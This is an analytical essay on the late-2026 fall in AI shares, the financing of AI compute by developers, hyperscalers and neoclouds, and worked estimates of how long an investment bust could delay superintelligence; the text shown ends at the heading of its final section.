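AI developers have also made large commitments to buy compute. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of it by the end of the decade, Hindustan Times reports. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that would be nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times OpenAI's run rate in November. Anthropic has agreed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and its commitments reach as much as $750 billion including chip leases (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It owes much of this regardless of how much its customers use Claude.

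Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives a higher total for Anthropic, with payments of more than $70 billion due within 12 months, more than $450 billion by 2030, and another $450 billion by 2045. Anthropic can probably pay the first $70 billion, because it would earn about that much in a year at its third-quarter rate.

Adding the developers' commitments to those of the hyperscalers would count some spending twice, because many of these commitments pay for the same data centres. Oracle, for instance, plans to pay for some of its buildings with money from OpenAI. If OpenAI paid less, Oracle would still owe its landlords and lenders.

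### How much revenue a year's spending needs

A rough calculation shows what customers would have to pay to make this worthwhile. Suppose that the whole $800 billion buys equipment that lasts five years and is then worthless, that investors want a return of 8% a year, and that 40% of revenue goes on electricity, staff and other running costs. Paying off $800 billion in five equal yearly instalments at 8% takes about $200 billion a year. The owners therefore need

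yearly revenue = $200 billion / (1 − 0.4) = about $330 billion

for each of the five years. Another $800 billion of spending the following year would need a further $330 billion. If they spent the same amount every year, they would need nearly $1.7 trillion a year by the fifth.

How long the equipment lasts matters more than the return investors want. If it lasts three years instead of five, the revenue needed for one year's spending rises from $330 billion to about $520 billion. If it lasts five years but investors want 18% instead of 8%, the revenue needed is about $430 billion. All these estimates are somewhat too high, because buildings last for decades and some of the spending is for ordinary cloud services and advertising.

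OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $120 billion a year at their latest rates, so they could not cover $330 billion even if they spent all their revenue on compute. But the hyperscalers also rent computers to thousands of other companies and use them in their own products. Amazon says it earns back the cost of a server in a little under three years. If all six companies did equally well on the full $800 billion, they would have more than $265 billion a year left after running costs, which is above the $200 billion they need. However, Amazon has an interest in making that claim, and a neocloud with a few large customers could do much worse.

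### From the October record to the December selling

Borrowing became more expensive before most AI shares fell. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time since 2023, and yields on long-term government debt reached levels last seen in 2002. Higher rates make distant profits worth less today. At 5% interest, $100 of profit ten years from now is worth $61, but at 8% it is worth only $46. A share that depended entirely on such profits would lose about a quarter of its value even if investors still expected the same profits.

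An index of chip makers' shares peaked in June, and the Nasdaq Composite, a broader index with many technology companies, reached its record on October 6. In mid-October, a chart of the rising yields on CoreWeave's bonds spread online. CoreWeave's shares and bonds fell sharply, and AI shares fell around the world.

Investors who were already worried about debt then began to worry about politics too. In the midterm elections on November 3, Democrats won control of Congress, and voters backed local measures to limit data centres. Two days later the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). By then the Nasdaq was more than 10% below its peak, a fall that investors call a correction.

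Chip makers' shares fell most that day. Their index dropped by as much as 11.2%, while Amazon lost 2.5% and Alphabet 2%, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). One likely reason is that a chip maker loses a sale when a data centre is cancelled, while a company that already has data centres may be able to charge more if nobody can build new ones. Amazon and Alphabet also have large businesses besides AI.

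By November 20, Nvidia's shares had fallen 47.5% since the Nasdaq's record high, compared with 17.9% for the Nasdaq and 11.6% for the S&P 500, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Jensen Huang's resignation had also unsettled investors, so part of Nvidia's fall was unrelated to demand for chips. The shares rallied when he returned, but the rally lasted only days.

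CNA (2026) reports that on November 25 the chip index was more than 43% below its June peak and Alphabet was about 35% below its midyear level. Dell, which makes AI servers, had just raised its sales and profit forecasts for the third time that year, but its shares still fell. Its rival HPE lost 16.3% in a day after raising its own forecast, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. Both companies expected to sell more than they had expected a few months earlier, so their share prices were a poor guide to how much AI equipment customers were ordering.

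The S&P 500 then had its best week since April 2025, but the selling resumed on December 4. The Nasdaq lost 2.36% and Oracle's shares fell to their lowest level in more than three years, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Investors had read that day that Nvidia would probably publish its quarterly report late and that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets.

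Interest rates, elections and a scandal at Nvidia are weak evidence about whether superintelligence is near. OpenAI's stalled revenue is more relevant, but it concerned one model from one company, while Anthropic's sales were still growing.

### Who could still borrow

When a bond's price falls, its yield rises, because a new buyer gets the same payments for less money. A bond that pays $9 a year and returns $100 after five years yields 9% if it costs $100 and about 18% if it costs $72. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18% on November 25, which means investors saw a serious risk of not getting their money back.

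CoreWeave would have to pay this high yield on new bonds, but the interest on bonds it has already sold doesn't change. The company had about $47 billion of debt at the end of September and revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter, according to the investor site's article *CoreWeave Aktie bricht um 13 Prozent ein* (2026). If it had to replace all that debt at 18%, it would pay about $8.5 billion a year in interest, or nearly 60% of its annualized third-quarter revenue. A shortage of customers was not the problem, since revenue had grown by 168% in a year.

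CoreWeave's managers responded that they would not sell ordinary bonds at such prices and would instead borrow against contracts with customers. On November 30, the company's banks began selling a loan backed by a contract with Meta. Investing News Network reports that this loan should get a much better credit rating than CoreWeave's other debt, presumably because lenders are relying on Meta to pay.

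That arrangement works less well for contracts with weaker customers. OpenAI accounts for up to $22.4 billion of CoreWeave's $132.5 billion in orders, or about 17%. After reports that OpenAI had missed targets, CoreWeave's shares fell almost 13% on December 4, to about a third of their highest price that year. A cautious lender would probably charge a higher rate on a loan that depended on OpenAI.

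Stronger companies' borrowing costs also came under pressure. The cost of insuring debt against default reached record levels for Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer. The Bank of England found that some private credit funds were becoming more selective about data-centre loans. But large companies could still borrow. SpaceX arranged $32 billion of debt to pay for access to chips in the third week of November, when the share sell-off was at its worst. Hyperscalers had raised more than $300 billion by selling bonds during the year.

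JPMorgan expects companies with good credit ratings to raise $450 billion for AI in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026). That would be hard to reconcile with a credit crunch, but it is a forecast, and the bank earns fees from selling bonds.

Even a complete halt to lending would not end the largest companies' spending. With only the $644 billion of cash they generated in the year to June, Moody's six companies could still pay for about 80% of their 2026 capex, but less than two-thirds of the $1 trillion or more that Moody's expects them to spend in 2027. Their cash flow would probably shrink too, because some of it comes from AI developers that depend on investors.

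### OpenAI raises less and Anthropic raises more

OpenAI originally wanted at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion by October 25 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*), so the elections can't have caused that cut. By early November it had received about $11 billion, and the round was expected to bring in no more than $20 billion (NDTV, *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*).

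This was a clear setback, though the new valuation was still 47% higher than in March. OpenAI has large reserves and could do without the missing $10 billion for now. That amount would cover less than three weeks of its compute commitments at their average rate from 2027 to 2030. The greater danger is that investors will be equally reluctant when OpenAI needs several times as much. OpenAI has also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026. Altman gave safety as the reason, but the delay closes off one source of money during a bad market.

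Anthropic did sell shares to the public, at $83 each, and began trading on November 19. Reports disagree about how much it raised because they count different parts of the sale. The company's own announcement, Anthropic (2026), settles the matter:

| Part of the sale | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Main public offering, 980 million shares | 81.3 |
| Extra shares that the banks had an option to buy | 12.2 |
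| **Total public offering** | **93.5** |
| Less shares sold by existing shareholders | −2.0 |
| **Anthropic's income from the public offering** | **91.6** |
| Shares sold privately to seven chip and cloud companies | 26.0 |
| **Anthropic's total income, before fees** | **117.6** |

The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding. The widely reported $81 billion covers only the main offering. The seven private buyers include Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, which also supply Anthropic, so more than a fifth of the money came from companies that will get some of it back as sales.

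Including the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September, Anthropic would have had almost $250 billion, over three times what it had to pay for compute in the following 12 months, before counting any revenue. So in one of the worst months for AI shares in years, a frontier developer raised enough money to keep going for a long time. Early in November, potential buyers had discussed valuing the company at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, but the price of $83 a share implied about $1.5 trillion.

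Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and fell as low as $73.85 on November 25. *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that they closed higher that day although other AI shares were falling. By December 3 they were 45% above the offering price of $83. Prices can swing like this when few shares are available, and the public offering covered only about 6% of the company. Somebody who bought at $111.50 and sold at $73.85 lost about a third of their investment, but that loss did not reduce the money Anthropic had raised in the offering.

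### The crash in Chinese AI shares

Chinese AI shares have crashed too. Companies in the STAR50, an index of leading Chinese technology firms, lost about $480 billion in value over several months, according to The Week's *Why China’s AI bubble is bursting*. Investors worried about high valuations, weak demand at home and limits on exports.

Competition also made it harder to see where profits would come from. Chinese developers often give their models away and charge for the computing power to run them. Customers can then take the same model to whichever company runs it most cheaply. That also limits what American developers can charge, so the Chinese crash may be a warning about profits in both countries.

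The crash is unlikely to spread directly to China, because China strictly limits foreign investment in its markets. But the crash weakens the prediction that China would take the lead if American investors gave up, since Chinese investors could give up at the same time. The Chinese government could still pay for the work, as it already does for chip factories. Alibaba and other large companies also have income from older businesses, so a lower share price wouldn't by itself force them to stop.

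### What companies have cut so far

Moody's made its spending forecasts while shares were falling and didn't lower them. On November 12 it expected American hyperscalers' capital spending to approach $1 trillion in 2027, with growth slowing, according to Báo Mới's *Chi tiêu cho AI của các tập đoàn công nghệ lớn* (2026). By November 30 it expected the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave to spend more than $1 trillion. It warned that higher financing costs could eventually slow the spending, especially at financially weaker companies.

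JPMorgan forecasts that AI capex, across a wider group of companies, will almost double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off. If investors had priced in years of rapid growth for a chip maker, its shares could lose much of their value if sales merely stopped rising. Developers would still have more compute every year, because $1.4 trillion a year would buy far more new chips than were wearing out. AI research could therefore speed up even if Nvidia's shares fell.

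Political opposition may reduce construction more than the fall in share prices does. The analyst Dan Ives expects companies to drop at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*. Ives now expects growth in capital spending to peak in 2027, one or two years earlier than he had thought. UBS estimates that pauses in construction threaten about 30% of the capacity due to be added in 2028.

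Both estimates appeared within two days of the election, so they are early guesses about possible cancellations. They also apply only to planned additions to capacity. If the country had 100 units of capacity and planned to add 40, losing 30% of the additions would leave it with 128 units instead of 140. Some of the lost capacity might be built abroad. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said every hyperscaler was considering whether to build outside the United States.

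Signs of caution are clearer around the smaller companies. Microsoft has tightened its oversight of some data-centre projects run by neoclouds, including Nebius. Banks paused a large loan for Nvidia chips in Malaysia days after the American government began requiring licences to ship them there, so the fall in AI shares probably wasn't the main cause.

Shortages make it harder to tell whether companies want less compute. Makers of memory chips for AI have sold almost all their output for 2027 and 2028, and connecting a data centre to the electricity grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe. If customers want 130 chips but factories can make only 100, orders could fall by 23% before factories sold fewer chips, so steady sales in 2027 could hide a large fall in demand.

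### Figures that would show an investment bust

After two months, it is too soon to tell whether the crash will become an investment bust. Much of what companies spend this winter will pay for buildings and equipment they ordered long before October. In the British railway boom, construction spending peaked two years after share prices did. If AI followed the same timetable, capital spending would keep rising until 2028 even though the bust had already begun.

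The following figures would be more informative than share prices.

| Figure | Position in late 2026 | What would suggest a bust |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of Moody's six companies | About $800 billion in 2026, and a forecast of over $1 trillion for 2027 | Several quarters of falling spending, with lower plans for later years |
| Bonds sold for AI by companies with good credit | $368 billion in 2026, and a forecast of $450 billion for 2027 | A large fall in sales because lenders refuse, even at high rates |
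| Orders for AI memory chips | Almost all output sold for 2027 and 2028 | Buyers cancel orders and prices collapse |
| CoreWeave's orders from customers | $132.5 billion | Large customers cancel contracts or pay late |
| Developers' revenue | Growing at Anthropic, flat at OpenAI | Falling revenue at several developers at once |
| New money for developers | $117.6 billion for Anthropic, and up to $20 billion for OpenAI | Failed funding rounds, even at much lower valuations |

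Bankruptcies among neoclouds would be weaker evidence, because a new owner could buy the chips cheaply and keep them running. Local bans on data centres would also reduce capex without showing that investors had lost interest.

The most important figure for superintelligence is how much compute developers use for research and training. A developer short of money would probably protect its paying customers and cut experiments first, because they bring in no revenue that year. Its revenue could hold up and its suppliers' data centres could stay full while it did much less work on future models. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research, training and free users in the first half of 2026, so it has a lot it could cut.

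## How long a bust could delay superintelligence

A bust would probably delay superintelligence by less time than the bust lasted, because chips and algorithms would keep improving while spending was low. In the worked example below, a five-year bust delays superintelligence by 2 to 3.5 years. The delay depends heavily on how fast algorithms can improve when researchers have less compute for experiments, and estimates of that differ widely.

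### The three factors and how fast they grow

Training a model with more compute usually makes it more capable. Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying the compute used in training by the gain in efficiency from better methods. A developer's compute depends in turn on how much it spends and how much a dollar buys, so

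growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Spending on the largest training runs has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Together with cheaper computing, this has increased the compute in those runs about fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI's 90% interval is four- to sixfold). But the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If both estimates are right, the largest runs are taking a bigger share of the world's chips every year, which can't continue for long.

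**Compute per dollar** has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, but in spurts. Epoch AI found almost no gain until mid-2024, then a rough doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate of 1.3-fold a year.

Growth in **algorithmic efficiency** is much harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of three- to fourfold a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold, but its range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

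The highest estimates, 16- to 60-fold per year, come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). They measure how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. Followers can learn from the leaders' published methods and from the answers of the leaders' models, so these estimates are a poor guide to how fast the leaders advance.

A bust would directly reduce spending. It would affect compute per dollar more slowly, because chip makers pay for new designs out of their sales. It could also slow progress in algorithms, because investors currently pay for many of the researchers and much of the compute used in experiments.

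### A worked example

Suppose that spending grows 2.5-fold a year, compute per dollar 1.4-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 10.5-fold a year. The time it takes to grow by any multiple is

years = log(multiple) / log(yearly growth)

so a further 10,000-fold takes 3.9 years.

If spending halves at once and then stays flat, effective compute grows only 4.2-fold a year. Because they start from a lower level, developers need 20,000-fold growth, which takes 6.9 years, a delay of three years. If algorithmic progress also slows to 1.7-fold a year because researchers can run fewer experiments, that growth takes 11.4 years.

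Spending never recovers in either case. If the old growth rates returned after five years, the totals would be 6.2 and 7.4 years, so the bust would have caused a delay of 2.2 or 3.5 years.

The delay is much shorter if algorithms improve quickly regardless of spending. The table below shows the delay at different rates of algorithmic progress for the earlier case, in which spending halves and stays flat.

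| Algorithmic progress per year | Years to 10,000-fold without a bust | Years if spending halves and stays flat | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.7 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| 3-fold | 3.9 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 10-fold | 2.6 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 50-fold | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The delay also depends on how fast spending would have grown without the bust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that if training compute kept growing fivefold a year, developers could train models in 2030 with about 3,000 times as much compute as today. If costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year for five years, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $525 billion, so spending growth has to slow at some point even if investors stay enthusiastic. If spending would have grown only 25% a year, roughly what Moody's forecasts imply for 2027, a 10,000-fold increase would take 5.6 years without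 a bust, and halving and freezing the spending would add only 1.3 years.

### Nobody knows the multiple

The figure of 10,000 is arbitrary. The same permanent cut in spending would delay superintelligence by 1.7 years if it needed only 100 times today's effective compute, and by 5.5 years if it needed 100 million times today's effective compute.

People have tried to estimate the multiple for AGI from the computing power of the human brain. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reviews the dates these estimates have produced. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed it to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's later model gave 2040, but compute and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

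*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested models like Davidson's. These models also estimate the requirements for AGI rather than for superintelligence. Today's methods may lack something that more compute can't supply, in which case no increase in compute would be enough.

### Whether algorithms improve without more compute

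Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the Epoch index, found that the best models had improved by about 0.55 points a year on their original scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They calculate that if training compute were held fixed, better algorithms alone would still add around 0.3 points a year. Progress would then continue at more than half its previous rate, although their range for the 0.3 is 0.1 to 0.5.

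This calculation assumes that researchers would keep finding improvements at the old rate, which they might not do with less compute for experiments.

Some improvements may also work well only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with an older kind of neural network called an LSTM. The transformer was about six times as efficient with a small amount of training compute, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times that amount. The switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the gains the paper measures, on a logarithmic scale, at the amounts of compute developers used in 2023. Apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore come largely from one old discovery that became more valuable as training runs grew. If the runs stopped growing, developers would keep the existing gain, but it would stop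 increasing.

The experiments used tiny models, and the estimate for modern ones extrapolates the trend across another five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's newsletter points out that models had recently improved a lot with little growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. But OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on good data, so a bust could slow this source of progress even if compute turned out not to matter.

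### A published model of a compute slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most direct attempt to model slower compute growth. It forecasts METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

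In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute. Ideas also get harder to find. Between 2019 and 2025 compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates. From these assumptions they derive a simple rule:

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute

If the time horizon has been doubling every seven months and compute growth halves, it will double every fourteen months instead.

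They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would be able to do one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, as the old trend suggested. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the time before them falls in the period of slower growth. OpenAI's projections don't assume a bust, so a bust would presumably cause longer delays.

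Under this rule, flat spending would also slow progress more in the worked example. Compute would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold, or about half a doubling a year instead of 1.8. Algorithmic progress would slow in the same proportion, from threefold a year to about 1.3-fold. A 10,000-fold increase in effective compute would then take almost 16 years.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which models of different sizes use the same algorithms. As the model predicts, the time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single rate explained about 91% of the variation. But the trend seems to flatten at the largest sizes. When they allowed for this, the delay in reaching one-week tasks grew from two years to seven, though they don't consider the evidence decisive.

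The paper's dates are probably too late, because Ho and colleagues note signs that the time horizon began doubling every four months in 2024. A more important weakness is that the paper assumes only compute limits algorithmic progress. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, the result changed only slightly, with halved compute growth cutting the growth of time horizons by 45% instead of 50%. AIs that do research could make a much larger difference, since developers can copy them, but the model explicitly excludes a runaway acceleration from software alone. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI has already begun to speed up research there.

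### What forecasters expect

METR's researchers were less pessimistic about compute limits in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They expected such limits to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but thought companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. That is plausible if chips or electricity run short, but in a bust developers would have less money for algorithms too.

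A reader of Benjamin Todd's article on AI stocks argued that a burst bubble would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because AI progress depends on investment growing exponentially. Todd agreed that a large, sustained fall in investment would slow AI a lot while it lasted. But he said past investment had already secured much of the coming growth in compute, so a cut might have no effect for a couple of years, and new advances might bring investors back by then. This persuaded the reader that a downward spiral, in which weaker models and lower investment keep causing each other, was less likely.

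Epoch AI's figures support Todd on timing, since a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. If effective compute in the worked example grows normally for the first two years, and spending then halves and stays flat, the delay falls from 3.0 years to 1.7. Todd also conceded that a crash in share prices had become more likely to reduce investment since he first wrote, because companies now borrow so much of the money.

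Some forecasters expect a slowdown even without a crash. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, investors prefer to scale up in steps and check the returns each time, and each step takes longer as projects get bigger. The AI Futures Project also allows for slower growth as developers run into limits on chips, investment, recruits and energy. In some of its simulations, AI goes from fully automating AI research to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades and developers need more compute to reach superintelligence, so a bust at that point could cause a long delay.

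How much spending growth might slow is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* extended the trend in Nvidia's revenue to estimate when AI could automate remote work. The estimate was about eight years if revenue grew exponentially. If yearly revenue instead kept rising by $20 billion each quarter, as it had been, automation would take centuries, which the author thought much too pessimistic. Nvidia's revenue has since grown almost three times as fast as that linear trend.

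### Who would take over the chips and the staff

When a neocloud fails, its lenders have the first claim on its chips. The security for CoreWeave's recent loan includes chips held in escrow, according to Waters (2026) in *The Pump Before the Dump*, a personal newsletter. Lenders don't want to run a data centre, so they would probably sell or lease the equipment to a company that does. Hyperscalers are the obvious buyers, and Anthropic could buy many chips with the cash from its share sale. The research firm Gartner predicts that 80% of neoclouds will close or be absorbed by 2030, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Turmoil hits AI buildout as neoclouds face pressure*.

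Some compute may already be getting cheaper. According to IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026), SpaceX cut its short-term rent for Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12 in late November 2026, and offered other chips from early 2027 for about $5. In NOWnews's *AI算力市場變天？* (2026), an executive at one company that runs AI models for customers said multi-year rents for some advanced Nvidia chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks. At a trading event for chip contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

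This is hardly a collapse yet. The rent for B200 chips, a type of Blackwell, rose 120% between January and October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, then fell only 8.8% in November, so it was probably still about twice its January level. Even six-year-old chips cost more to rent in October than at the start of the year. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that analysts at New Street Research think SpaceX was merely bringing small customers' prices closer to what Anthropic and Google already paid.

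If rents did fall by 35%, the same money would rent 54% more compute. A developer whose budget had halved could still rent 77% as much as before. But developers with long contracts would have to keep paying the old prices, so the benefit would go mainly to companies that had committed to less. The benefit would also be temporary, because chip makers won't keep selling new chips for less than they cost to make.

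Researchers can move even more easily than chips. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that had raised more than $1 billion but struggled to find a business. If one frontier developer failed, its rivals would probably hire its researchers too, and learn many of its methods from them. If all the developers were cutting jobs, some researchers would go to universities or leave the field, and fewer students would enter it. OpenAI's staff has been growing about 1.6-fold a year, by an estimate that Whitfill and colleagues use, so even keeping its staff the same size would be a big change.

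Only companies with profits from other businesses could keep paying. If the six companies that Moody's follows cut their capital spending by about 20%, to what their own cash covers, the cut itself would add a delay of only about five weeks in the worked example. Each year without spending growth after that would add almost five months.

### How a bust could do more lasting harm

Suppliers might not be ready when investors returned. Data centres need dozens of industrial products, such as generators and cooling units, and Sequoia Capital notes that a delay in any of them can hold up a whole project. Manufacturers must decide years ahead how many factories to build, and those that lost money on the last expansion would be slow to start another. The chip maker SK Hynix has already dropped plans to sell shares in its data-storage business, Solidigm, a sale it had expected to ease the burden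 of investment, Formosa Deportiva reports. Shortages that held spending flat for two years after investors returned would add about nine months to the delay in the worked example.

Chips might also improve more slowly. If compute per dollar grew 1.2-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold, the 6.9 years in the example would become 7.7.

A crash could also make the public more hostile to AI. In a Gallup survey cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 62% of Americans said they owned stocks in 2025, and another survey found that about 54% of people with incomes between $30,000 and $80,000 had investment accounts. Many voters would lose savings, and some would blame an industry they already distrusted. If they elected a government that froze the size of training runs by law, a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute would take 8.4 years, even if algorithms still improved threefold a year. It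 would take just as long if investors returned.

Developers short of money would also favour products they could sell within months. That could be the bust's most serious harm to progress if superintelligence depends on solving a problem that more effective compute can't overcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks two limitations of current AI are especially plausible candidates: it doesn't keep learning from experience after training, and it needs far more data than people do. Work on such problems might bring no return for years, so it would be easy to cut. But a bust that discredited the current approach could push some researchers towards these problems, as happened when expert systems failed.

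### Three cases compared

The table below uses invented figures to compare three kinds of downturn. After each one, growth returns to its original rates. Without a downturn, reaching 10,000 times today's effective compute would take 3.9 years.

| Case | Spending | Compute per dollar | Algorithmic efficiency | Years to 10,000-fold | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market correction | Flat for one year | Grows 1.4-fold a year | Grows 3-fold a year | 4.3 | 0.4 |
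| Five-year investment bust | Halves, then flat for five years | Grows 1.4-fold a year | Grows 1.7-fold a year | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| Full AI winter | Falls by 90% for 15 years | Grows 1.2-fold a year | Grows 1.2-fold a year | 17.6 | 13.7 |

In a market correction, companies delay new projects but finish those they have started, and researchers barely notice. A delay of a few months would be hard to distinguish from the usual gap between models. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 looks most like this case, but even this case may overstate the delay, since analysts still expect spending to rise in 2027.

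In the five-year bust, slower algorithmic progress causes more of the delay than the initial halving of spending, which alone adds less than four months. A government or a rich company could therefore shorten the delay a lot by paying for experiments, without replacing all the money that investors had withdrawn.

In the full winter, however, the delay is almost as long as the downturn, because effective compute would grow only about 24-fold in 15 years, less than it would normally grow in a year and a half. The assumption that the old growth rates then return immediately is also least plausible here, because companies would have to train new teams and rebuild supply chains. A winter this deep would probably require investors to lose faith in the technology or governments to restrict it, not just a shortage of money.

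The timing of a bust could matter as much as its depth. If developers had already automated their research and algorithms were improving tenfold a year when a bust halved spending and kept it flat, the 10,000-fold increase would take 3.8 years. That is slightly less time than in the original example, where algorithms improved threefold a year and there was no bust.

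## Whether the effort is likely to succeed in the end

The delays in the last section are based on the assumption that enough effective compute would eventually produce superintelligence, but nobody knows whether it would. Human brains are strong evidence that AGI is possible, and no known law of physics limits intelligence to the human level, so superintelligence is probably possible too. But people can take centuries to build a technology that is possible, or choose not to build it. In the long run, a lasting ban could be a bigger obstacle than an investment bust.

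### Why superintelligence is probably possible

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and it evolved without any understanding of intelligence to guide the process. Its evolution was also constrained in ways that engineers are not, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal and early humans had to find enough food to fuel a large brain. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors can switch billions of times a second.

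None of this shows that anyone can build a mind by adding power and speed, but it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already reached the limit of possible intelligence. Even an AI that reasoned no better than a good chemist would have large advantages. If it thought ten times as fast and its developer ran 10,000 copies, the copies would together do 100,000 years of a chemist's thinking every year, although experiments would still take just as long.

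Researchers can also try several approaches: enlarging language models further, training models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, designing systems that keep learning after release, or copying the human brain. The last is a long way off. In 2024 scientists published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many.

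Having several methods to try makes success much more likely than having only one, if the methods can fail separately. If three methods each had an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%. If there were also a 30% chance of a problem that stopped all three from working, the chance of success would fall to 55%.

AI models' test scores have been rising fast. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 scored 62.7% in September. GPT-6 scored 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's features for managing its working memory. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch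 AI, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, though Epoch AI corrected the set in between.

These tests can't show whether AI will far surpass the best people, because almost anybody can learn the games and the people who set the mathematics problems already knew the answers. Original research is better evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check, and warned that the others could contain errors. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can often check whether an answer is right.

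### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) puts forward what he calls the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless people more or less stop doing science and developing technology, they will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them.

He reasons that general progress eventually makes a neglected technology easy to develop, or opens an indirect route to the same capability. Suppose that superintelligence needs a $10 billion training run and nobody will pay for it. If compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, the same run will cost $1 million after 27 years, which a university department could afford. If better algorithms also cut the compute it needs by two-thirds each year, the price will fall that far in a little over six years.

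The condition is about science and technology as a whole, so it would still hold after a bust in AI investment, or under a ban on superintelligence if other research continued. The conjecture therefore implies that such a ban would eventually fail if superintelligence is possible.

Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A technology might be consistent with the laws of physics but too difficult to develop even with endless effort. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even as they continue other research. He also offers a weaker version, in which people eventually obtain most of the important capabilities, and superintelligence could be an exception. The conjecture's condition could also fail, for instance if humanity died out or civilisation repeatedly collapsed.

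Even if the conjecture is true, it gives no date, so someone who accepts it could expect superintelligence in 2030 or in 3000. The conjecture is a good reason to doubt that a possible technology will stay unbuilt forever, but it is weak evidence about whether today's companies will build superintelligence.

### How the effort could fail

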